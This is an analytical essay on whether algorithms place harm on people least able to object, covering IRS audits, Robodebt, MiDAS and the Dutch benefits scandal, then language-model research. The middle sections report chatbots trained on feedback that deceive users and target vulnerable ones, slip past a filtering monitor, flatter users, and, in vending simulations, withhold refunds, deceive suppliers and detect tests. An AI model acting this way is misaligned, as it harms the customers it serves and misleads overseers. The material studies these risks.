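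Selecting audits by predicted underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would cost more, because the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing a claimant with such income costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. By these averages, an audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, but would find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax. The cheaper audits still find more per dollar of staff time, so an agency short of staff has a reason to keep the objective that produces the larger racial gap.

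Elzayn and colleagues trace the gap to the objective and the predictors rather than to differences in taxpayers' ability to contest an audit. They raise that possibility only in a footnote, where they observe that the cheapest audits are those in which the IRS denies a credit because the taxpayer never replied, and that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. They did not test whether this affected whom the IRS selected. Their study is good evidence that an algorithm's objective can shift a burden from one group to another even if the algorithm doesn't use race, but it doesn't show that differences in recourse caused the shift.

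### When cheap audits count as good audits

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the same random audits to study income. The highest earners are the most likely to misreport their taxes, and they misreport the largest amounts on average. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million. Black and colleagues trained several models on the random audits and simulated which taxpayers each would select for audit.

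More flexible machine-learning models were better at predicting who had misreported by at least $200, but they moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Models that predicted the size of an error instead of its likelihood moved audits back toward high earners and found more revenue.

The type of prediction a model makes can change who gets audited. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of having made a $300 error, and another has a 40% chance of having made a $10,000 error. A model that predicts the likelihood of an error selects the first taxpayer, while one that predicts the amount selects the second, whose expected error is $4,000 instead of $270. But if auditing the first taxpayer by mail costs $23 and a fuller audit of the second costs $370, the first audit returns about $12 for each dollar spent and the second about $11. An agency that wants the highest return on investment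 would therefore audit the first taxpayer, despite the smaller error.

When Black and colleagues fully optimized for return on investment in their simulations, audits also fell almost exclusively on lower-income taxpayers, even though the model was predicting amounts. Requiring audit rates to rise with income cost a modest amount of revenue, while standard techniques for making algorithms fairer cost much more.

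Of the objectives in these two studies, return on investment is the closest to expected liability, because a taxpayer who argues and sends documents takes up the examiner's time and raises the cost of the audit. Auditing someone who never replies yields a higher return, even if both owe the same tax. But business accounts also take longer to check than a claim for a child, whether or not the taxpayer contests the audit. The simulations did not separate these costs, so they show the burden shifting toward people whose cases are cheap to audit, but not that the cases are cheap because those people have little recourse.

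A tax agency can pursue a high return from audits without auditing poorer people. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. They used the IRS's detailed internal accounts, while Black and colleagues counted only the time examiners recorded on each case. An agency that counts only the immediate return will also overvalue mail audits. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that people generally report their taxes more accurately after a face-to-face audit, but sometimes less accurately after an audit by mail.

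### Audits by mail, where silence counts against the taxpayer

In 2019 the IRS conducted 92% of its audits of people with incomes below $50,000 by mail, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the agency. Most of these people had claimed the EITC. The IRS sends a letter asking for documents, such as proof that a child lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year. If it receives no reply by the deadline, it generally denies the claim. The IRS conducts about two thirds of its audits of EITC claimants before paying the refund, so claimants in those audits who don't reply generally don't receive the money.

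In a large sample of mail audits of EITC claimants from 2008 to 2015, just over three quarters ended with the IRS denying the credit because its letter was undeliverable, the taxpayer did not reply, or the reply was insufficient. Some of these people presumably knew they had no valid claim. Others may have moved, misunderstood the letter or been unable to collect the documents. The lack of a reply does not show which of these explanations applies.

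These taxpayers have good recourse on paper, since they can appeal within the IRS or take the dispute to the Tax Court for a $60 fee if they file within 90 days. Getting help is harder. In fiscal year 2025, only 26% of callers to the agency's main telephone lines spoke to an employee, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The service's *Correspondence Audits* records a proposal to give each person who responds to a mail audit a single examiner with a direct phone number. The IRS refused, saying it relies on mail audits because they are efficient.

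Unanswered letters also improve one of the agency's measures of performance. The "no-change rate" is the share of audits that end without any change to the tax return, and a low rate suggests that the IRS is choosing the right returns to audit. Suppose the IRS audits 100 people, 40 of whom filed correctly. If all 40 prove it, the no-change rate is 40%. If 20 of them never reply, the rate drops to 20%, even though the IRS audited the same returns and wrongly denied 20 claims.

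The recent figures are consistent with this concern. For people with incomes below $50,000, the no-change rate fell from 11.6% in fiscal 2023 to 5.6% in 2024 and 2.9% in 2025. The share who did not respond rose by more than ten percentage points in 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate Service warns the IRS to make sure it is selecting better cases, not people who are unlikely to respond.

The increase in taxpayers who didn't reply probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the no-change rate. If half of these taxpayers had replied in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and replies had succeeded equally often in both years, the rate would have fallen only to about 4.5%. The effect could be larger if very few people were replying to begin with, or if those who stopped replying mostly had valid claims. The IRS had also changed how it selected returns, and it lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025.

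The no-change rate therefore has the same flaw as the hypothetical insurer's count of successful appeals. A model trained on past mail audits could learn to select people who don't respond if its training data labels every unanswered letter a false claim. The incentive in the warning is real, but nobody has shown that it affects the IRS's models.

### A 2025 inspection of the system in use

The IRS acknowledged the racial gap in 2023 and began to change how it selects EITC claimants. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the agency, examined those changes in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The division responsible for most of these audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, 53% fewer than the year before. It also introduced a new scoring model and prepared to test two machine-learning systems. One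 is a possible alternative to the existing program for checking whether people qualify for credits. The other selects claimants with questionable business expenses, following the Stanford team's finding that business returns contain larger errors.

Fewer audits expose fewer people to mistakes, but the remaining audits may be no more evenly distributed. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The agency planned to wait until most cases had closed and then estimate the race of the people it had audited, but it had not decided how to use the results. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

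The IRS told inspectors that it wanted people with similar levels of noncompliance to face a similar risk of audit. But according to TIGTA, the IRS judges audits by the money assessed, the refunds it avoids paying and the no-change rate. All three measures can improve when an eligible person doesn't answer a letter. Unless the IRS also examines unanswered cases, the new models could appear successful because eligible people didn't reply.

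### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. Staff had previously done more of this checking themselves, including by contacting employers. If the person didn't provide the details, the system often divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

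This method fails when someone's earnings vary. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then has no work and claims benefits until June. That income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits and issue a demand for repayment, even though the student had reported everything correctly. Benefit recipients with casual, seasonal or otherwise irregular work were therefore the most exposed.

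Before the scheme began, government lawyers had doubted that averaging was legal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and other rulings against the method followed. The government accepted the losses in individual cases and kept using averaging on other people. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were public. Decisions at the first level were not normally published, so most people with similar debts had no way to learn that the tribunal had rejected the method.

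The government could keep the scheme going by accepting losses in individual appeals, since each loss cancelled only one debt, while a public ruling could have ended the entire program. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency dropped the debt before the court could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato's case then ended when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, shortly after announcing that it would stop relying on averages alone.

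In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million it had collected on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt is good evidence that recourse affected who kept an unlawful debt. People who won an appeal escaped the debt, while people with the same kind of debt who didn't appeal continued to pay. This difference arose because officials corrected only the cases that reached the tribunal, not because the software predicted who would object. The agency also initially kept certain vulnerable recipients out of the automated process, which is some evidence that it did not deliberately pursue the people least able to object.

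### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' wage records and flagged differences as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a period in which someone had worked for only a few weeks. It then sent the person a short questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking when their claims ended. If the person didn't respond within about ten days, or gave an answer that the software classified as an admission, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without any employee reviewing the case.

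Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The state could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds, so some people learned of the accusation only when it did, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. The fund that received the penalties grew from a few million dollars to more than $150 million.

Michigan later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the software alone and reversed 93% of them. It also reviewed cases in which employees had played some part, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. These figures include cases that nobody had appealed, which an overturn rate would leave out.

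The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after affected workers and a union sued in federal court. A separate lawsuit over the money the state had seized continued for years and led to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

MiDAS treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as evidence of fraud, so people who received the questionnaire and understood it had a better chance of avoiding a false finding. Recourse therefore affected which mistakes became penalties. But the state's review did not compare people who answered with people who didn't. And because 93% of the software's accusations were wrong, it is unlikely to have been carefully targeting people with little recourse.

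### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model, trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, to score the risk that an application contained an error. Employees reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The model gave an application a higher score if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* called this discrimination, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully.

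The model selected parents for investigation, but a separate policy caused most of the financial damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back. A missing document or an unpaid contribution of a few hundred euros could leave a family owing tens of thousands. The authority also denied payment plans to many parents it accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Low-income families were especially vulnerable because they received the largest allowances and had the least savings to repay them with.

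Many parents contested these decisions, but the authority withheld documents from some of them and gave others files with most of the text blacked out. The country's highest administrative court also supported reclaiming the full amount until October 2019, when it accepted that the authority could demand a smaller repayment.

Journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families gradually exposed what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had committed an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

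Unlike in Robodebt, contesting a debt in this case often made no difference. Weak recourse let the harm continue for years, but there is little evidence that it determined which families suffered. The model's use of nationality and the severity of the repayment policy better explain who was harmed. Applicants without Dutch nationality may have found it harder to appeal, but the model's designers could have included nationality because they associated it with fraud, without considering who would object.

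### Did recourse affect who was harmed?

None of these cases proves that an algorithm selected people because they were unlikely to contest its decisions. The IRS's mail audits give the most reason to suspect it, because an audit costs less and looks correct when the taxpayer doesn't reply. Simpler explanations, such as a crude way of calculating income or the use of nationality, account for whom Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch model selected.

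The evidence is better for what happens after selection. In the mail audits, Robodebt and MiDAS, the agency decided by default against anyone who did not respond. If it made the same mistake about two people, and only one replied or appealed, only that person could avoid the loss. This places more of the residual harm on people with less recourse, even if the algorithm selects people at random. Of the three, only the mail audits come with evidence that a disadvantaged group is less likely to respond.

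This effect comes from the rule about silence, which an agency can apply with paper forms as easily as with software. Automation enlarged the effect by letting agencies send far more letters than their staff could follow up. Whether an algorithm shifts harm further depends on what it learns from the unanswered cases. The IRS could test this by training one model that counts an unanswered audit as a proven overclaim and another that treats its outcome as unknown. If the first model selected more people who rarely reply but found no more genuine overclaims, then the way the agency records silence would be shifting audits toward people with less recourse.

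## Can a language model learn to mistreat only the users who will not object?

The government algorithms worked from records such as tax returns and wage data. A chatbot also has the conversation, which gives clues about who would notice a bad answer or complain. Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems that produce text. In a 2024 experiment, a language model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to give harmful answers to the few users who would approve of them and to treat everyone else well.

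The experiment is direct evidence that training can teach a model which users to harm, but only indirect evidence on the liability hypothesis, because the researchers rewarded the model for approval rather than for lower liability.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, while paid raters are expensive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what might happen if a company trained a chatbot on these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios.

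The chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from each user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to give more replies like those in the first set and fewer like those in the second. Then they repeated the process with the updated chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

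They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the user brought | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or do something else harmful | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
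| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | A question that revealed the user's views | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means. At first they made every user gameable, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

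### Why 2% of users were enough

Many people who ask a therapist for help would rather hear a hard truth than get encouragement for a habit they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Only the "gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent. The chatbot could read these descriptions, much as a commercial chatbot can read saved notes about a user.

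Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Invented ratings show why training can favor targeting such a small group. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 7.92, one that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the gameable users and gives the rest good advice averages 8.02. The company would see its average rating rise by a tenth of a point and would have little reason to suspect a problem.

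The chatbot learned to target these users even when their descriptions did not mention gullibility. In another version of the experiment, the descriptions differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

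When the two groups gave identical information at the start, the chatbot had to use the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with everyone else. Half of the users in this version were gameable, and the researchers expect the error rates to depend on that proportion. A chatbot that is unsure which kind of user it is talking to has less to gain from a harmful reply when most users would punish it.

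### The booking that never happened

In the booking setting, the chatbot's attempt to make the reservation always failed with an error the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. At other times it kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

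A real traveler would eventually discover the lie, but perhaps only at the airport, long after rating the conversation. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, the traveler would not yet have named the injury when giving the rating. A company that trained its chatbot on complaints would have the same problem if it counted only those that arrived in the first few days.

In the booking case, the model learned to cause harm that nobody would notice in time. It did not single out particular users, because none of them could see the error. The therapy results differ because they show a model choosing which users to mistreat. With real customers, the booking lie might still hurt some more than others, since some would check for a confirmation email and some could afford another ticket.

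### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on publicly available safety tests, so a company relying on those scores could have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the review stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers had shown the reviewer the hidden errors and told it that concealing them was deceptive, but it still missed much of this subtler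 steering.

In the therapy and political settings, the reviewer removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. A company that screened its chatbot's replies for legal risk might get a similar result. The screening could remove false statements that a customer could sue over but leave vague discouragement, which is much harder to complain about.

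Public tests for toxic language and sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, missed most of what the chatbots had learned. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, there was no difference. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that set off such specific behavior. GPT-4o-mini could recognize the overt harm when it examined conversations like those used in training, but only the company that trained a model has those conversations.

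When the researchers let the chatbot reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user and rarely expressed openly harmful motives, but it quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed good. Someone reading the reasoning might therefore have noticed the manipulation, though Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

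### How far the result carries over to complaints and lawsuits

The users and their ratings were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic, since real booking systems don't fail every time and risky choices don't always turn out well. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a model could find real users to game even if people resembled the gameable simulated users only in rare cases. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead the raters, though in lower-stakes tasks.

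Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small and old by current standards. Williams and colleagues got similar increases in harmful behavior with three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but reruns on newer models are hard to find. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites the experiment, Wen's study and newer research by Hu and others as evidence that feedback, bad training examples and biased users can make models manipulative or dishonest. It also lists attempts to prevent this by adding training rewards that address deception or having models monitor themselves. The newer research makes the general risk more credible, but it doesn't establish that a current model would single out 2% of its users.

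A larger difference is that gameable users gave harmful answers high ratings, whereas people with little recourse usually stay silent. If a company trains its chatbot only by penalizing complaints, a good answer and a bad answer that draws no complaint receive the same score. Training would then fail to protect silent customers, but the score would not push the chatbot toward harming them.

That reason arises when harming a customer also saves the company money, as when an insurer makes a low offer to a claimant who is unlikely to hire a lawyer. If a company trained a chatbot to keep as much money as possible after paying for complaints, refusing a valid refund would raise the chatbot's score with customers who seldom complain and lower it with those who often do. In the therapy setting, harmful encouragement similarly raised the score with some simulated users and lowered it with others.

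The simulated users also rated every conversation immediately, whereas lawsuits are rare and may take years, so a model would have few of them to learn from. Complaints and appeals arrive sooner and in larger numbers. A company could remove most of the delay by scoring each conversation with a litigation-propensity model as soon as it ended.

Complaints, like the feedback in the experiment, come from the person the chatbot was talking to. In ordinary training, Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that rater's weaknesses. If customers who write in a certain way seldom complain, a chatbot trained on complaints could learn to treat them differently without any concept of legal recourse, just as the model in the experiment learned to target people who liked red.

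### User ratings in a real product

OpenAI has since reported a problem with user ratings in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

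The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on a Friday and began reversing it the following Monday.

This is direct evidence that a leading company trained a widely used model partly on user approval, and that measures of approval did not reveal the model's harmful behavior. It is not evidence of selective harm, because OpenAI did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users worse than others, though it found that saved memories about a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

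### When a company gives the chatbot a hidden goal

A chatbot may not need special training to take advantage of someone. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants for fictional companies. They first asked each model which of two options it would recommend to a customer. Then they added a hidden instruction to promote the other option and compared the model's responses to customers whose messages differed by one sentence, which said, for example, that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue.

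In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the hidden instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice, and 12 of those did so by exploiting a customer's distress or financial strain. To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much the instruction increased this exploitation for the vulnerable customer, then subtracted the increase for an otherwise identical customer who was not vulnerable. The table shows the result for the nine open models when the instruction was only to get the customer to choose the company's option.

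| What the vulnerable customer said | Extra exploitation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Money is extremely tight | 10.4 |
| Very anxious and unable to think straight | 6.7 |
| Has nobody to talk the decision through with | no effect |
| Doesn't understand how these things work | –3.4 |

The last two results count against any simple claim that models target whoever is least able to object. The models did not exploit users more when they didn't understand a product or had nobody to advise them, though such users would seem the easiest to mislead. Anxiety or lack of money may just be easier to turn into a sales argument.

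Newer models varied. The newest Gemini model that Jiang and colleagues tested showed a stronger effect, of 21.6 points for financial strain and 19.4 for distress. GPT-5.4-mini used financial strain less often against people who were short of money than against people who weren't, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's choice. These large differences suggest that developers can influence the behavior.

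Jiang and colleagues measured what the chatbots wrote, not whether customers followed the advice. But they cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from a GPT-4o adviser with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful, so a company that relied on those ratings would not have detected the harm.

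The hidden goals in Jiang's study were about sales, and the customers disclosed their circumstances but not their willingness to complain. A small change would make the study a direct test of recourse. Two otherwise identical customers could ask for a refund, with only one mentioning a lawyer, and the researchers could compare how often the chatbot offered each of them the money.

### Shop agents that keep the refund

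AI agents that run simulated shops face something closer to the trade-off between saving money and risking a complaint. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Suppliers can cheat or go bankrupt, and customers can write in for refunds, which lower the score.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, promised one customer a $3.50 refund. According to Inc., it then weighed the risk that the customer would escalate, decided not to pay, and later listed "Refund Avoidance" as one of its strategies. This resembles an expected-liability calculation for a single customer. A later model, Claude Opus 5, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid customers only $8.54 across six competitive runs. Anthropic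 had described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioral audit, but a model may do well across a broad audit and still treat customers badly when its only goal is profit.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that the model was less deceptive than its predecessors but made less money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier behavior. It lied to a supplier and tried to fix prices, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect, not on how much harm it does. If that is right, a customer who cannot detect the harm would have less protection, but Andon Labs cautions against reading too much into one test. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three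 of these newer models deceived suppliers.

These results are harder to interpret because the instructions tell models to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance. A model could reasonably read that as permission to be ruthless, although Andon Labs says in its slides for AI Engineer (2026) that the test creates incentives without prompting misbehavior.

Models may also behave differently because they detect that nobody is getting hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, identified the test and treated customer complaints as exam questions.

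Unpaid refunds can also come from confusion. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier trial in which a Claude model promised refunds that it never processed. The model also said it wore a blazer and tie and could meet customers in person, so it probably was not following a careful plan to save money.

An agent that deliberately refuses to pay customers is not shifting harm toward those least likely to object if it treats every customer the same. To detect such a shift, testers would have to make some simulated customers more likely to escalate than others and check whether the agent paid those customers more often.

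### Worse answers without a motive

A model can also give worse service to people with less education or weaker English without having learned anything about who complains. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 factual questions preceded by short descriptions of the user. The models tended to answer less accurately when the description suggested little formal education or limited English. Claude 3 Opus also refused nearly 11% of questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% with no description.

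The questions were the same for every user, so the gap came from the description of the person, not from clumsy wording. The models might have learned this from human writing, which is often condescending to people with little education, or from the preferences of the people who rated their answers. The study cannot separate these causes, and the models it tested are now old, so the gap may be quite different in size today.

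Unlike poorer accuracy of this kind, learned selective harm should appear or grow after a company trains a model on ratings or complaints, and it should affect users with whatever trait predicts that they will not object. In the favorite-color version of the therapy experiment, nothing before training would have led the model to treat people who liked red worse, so the difference must have come from training. If less educated users receive worse answers before training on ratings or complaints begins, something else is causing the difference.

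Poorer accuracy for some users could still shift harm toward them later. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 mistakes with fluent, well-educated users, who report 30 of them, and 150 mistakes with other users, who report 5. If the company fixes only the reported mistakes, 70 will remain in the first group and 145 in the second. The second group's share of the mistakes will have risen from 60% to 67%, even though the model never learned to treat anyone worse.

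## When does fear of liability lead to withdrawal of service instead?

The chatbots and shop agents in these experiments had to deal with every customer who wrote to them. A hospital, an employer or a software company can often choose whom to serve or hire, so it can also reduce its liability by turning away people whose injuries would be expensive. This withdrawal can harm people because the law protects them well, unlike drift, which harms people who struggle to enforce their rights.

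Withdrawal pays when the expected liability from serving someone exceeds the margin earned from serving them. In the notation of the expected-liability model, the condition is

p·D·h > m

where h is the chance of injuring the person after the provider has taken its chosen precautions, and m is the money left over after paying for them.

Suppose a clinic earns a margin of $300 on a procedure, and each injury costs it $100,000 on average, counting injuries that never lead to a claim. A patient with a 1-in-1,000 risk of injury adds $100 of expected liability, so the clinic accepts. A frailer patient with a 1-in-250 risk adds $400, so the clinic refuses. If frail patients claimed half as often, each would add only $200 and the clinic would treat them. A reform that made it easier for them to sue could therefore lead the clinic to refuse them, unless it could cheaply make the procedure safer or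 charge more for it. Avraham's obstetrician, who stayed out of a poorer neighbourhood because of the cost of liability insurance, faced much the same calculation.

### Doctors who are liable for unequal algorithms

*Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) applies this reasoning to medical AI. It starts from an American rule, based on the nondiscrimination section of the Affordable Care Act, that forbids healthcare providers to discriminate through decision-support tools. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find and reduce disparities in the tools they use. The rule applies to doctors and hospitals, not to the firms that build the tools.

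In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, only one of which will help the patient. An AI tool recommends one, but it is less accurate for disadvantaged patients than for advantaged ones because the data needed to improve it for them cost more. The doctor faces a liability cost only if she follows a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient and the tool is less accurate for that group. She faces none if she ignores the tool and makes the same mistake herself.

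A doctor who is 70% sure of a treatment will be right 70% of the time without the AI. If she follows an AI that is 80% accurate, she will be right 80% of the time, whatever she thought beforehand. She uses the AI when

ρ·b − c + θ·[r − (1 − ρ)·ℓ] > q·b

Here ρ is the AI's accuracy, q is the doctor's own confidence, and b is the value of the right treatment. When the doctor uses the AI, the patient bears c in fees or discomfort and the doctor earns r. Her liability for a wrong recommendation is ℓ, and θ is the weight she gives her own interests. Since ℓ is zero for advantaged patients, raising it makes the AI less attractive to her only when she treats disadvantaged ones. She still treats them, but consults the AI only when she is especially unsure.

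This account of withdrawal assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same. But the firm earns a fee each time a doctor uses its product, so it loses money when doctors stop using it for one group. As liability grows, the firm spends more on accuracy for disadvantaged patients. Eventually it switches to a design that is equally accurate across groups, which removes the liability. The table shows the results for one set of example numbers from the paper, with liability on a scale where the right treatment is worth 2.

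| Liability | Accuracy, disadvantaged | Accuracy, advantaged | Disadvantaged patients for whom the doctor uses AI | Advantaged patients for whom the doctor uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9% | 96.2% | 37.9% | 82.3% |
| 0.089 | 75.0% | 96.2% | 37.8% | 82.3% |
| Just under 0.375 | 78.4% | 96.2% | 38.7% | 82.3% |
| 0.375 or more | 83.5% | 83.5% | 57.1% | 57.1% |

The use of AI for disadvantaged patients falls and then rises, as the paper predicts, but in this example the fall is only a tenth of a percentage point. If the firm had left its accuracy at 73.9%, use would have dropped to about 28% as liability approached 0.375. The size of the withdrawal therefore depends heavily on how the firm responds. If a firm needs months to collect data and retrain its product, patients might face the larger drop in the meantime.

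### What the model's results depend on

The initial fall depends on making doctors liable for using the AI but not for failing to use it. Luan and colleagues leave out ordinary malpractice liability, which could penalize a doctor for ignoring a useful tool. They also treat liability as an expected cost of each mistake, although the actual rule requires only reasonable efforts.

The later rise depends on the firm being able to profit from both groups. If the fee is high enough, the firm improves accuracy so readily that use never falls. If serving disadvantaged patients is too unprofitable, the firm may never switch to an equal design and may abandon that part of the market. Luan and colleagues point out that patients for whom doctors avoid the AI may be missing from the data used to retrain it, which would make it less accurate for them. Doctors could then avoid using it for these patients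 even more.

A regulator could instead require equal accuracy. In the same example, with no liability, this would lower the average benefit to advantaged patients by about 3.5% and to disadvantaged patients by about 0.4%. Advantaged patients lose because the firm meets the requirement mainly by spending less on accuracy for them. Disadvantaged patients get a more accurate tool but lose because doctors use it for 57% of them instead of 38%. In many of the added cases, the doctor was already fairly confident, so the better advice is not worth its cost to the patient.

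This surprising result comes from paying doctors to use the AI. With these example numbers, patients in both groups would do even better if doctors never used it. Luan and colleagues find that if using the AI hurt a doctor's reputation enough to outweigh the payment, the mandate would help disadvantaged patients and harm only advantaged ones. The model is therefore a weak argument against equal accuracy where doctors have no financial reason to overuse the AI. Some withdrawal is also good for patients, because doctors who face little liability may be overusing the AI.

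The model shows how stronger protection could reduce access to AI, but it contains no data on what doctors do. The closest evidence on actual behavior comes from surgery and employment, and none of it involves AI.

### Heart surgeons and their published death rates

In December 1991 New York State began publishing death rates for surgeons who perform coronary bypass operations. The state adjusts the rates for how sick each surgeon's patients were. A surgeon who thinks the adjustment is too small can still improve their published rate by declining patients who seem likely to die. The penalty for a high rate is a damaged reputation rather than a lawsuit, so the published rates are only an analogy for liability.

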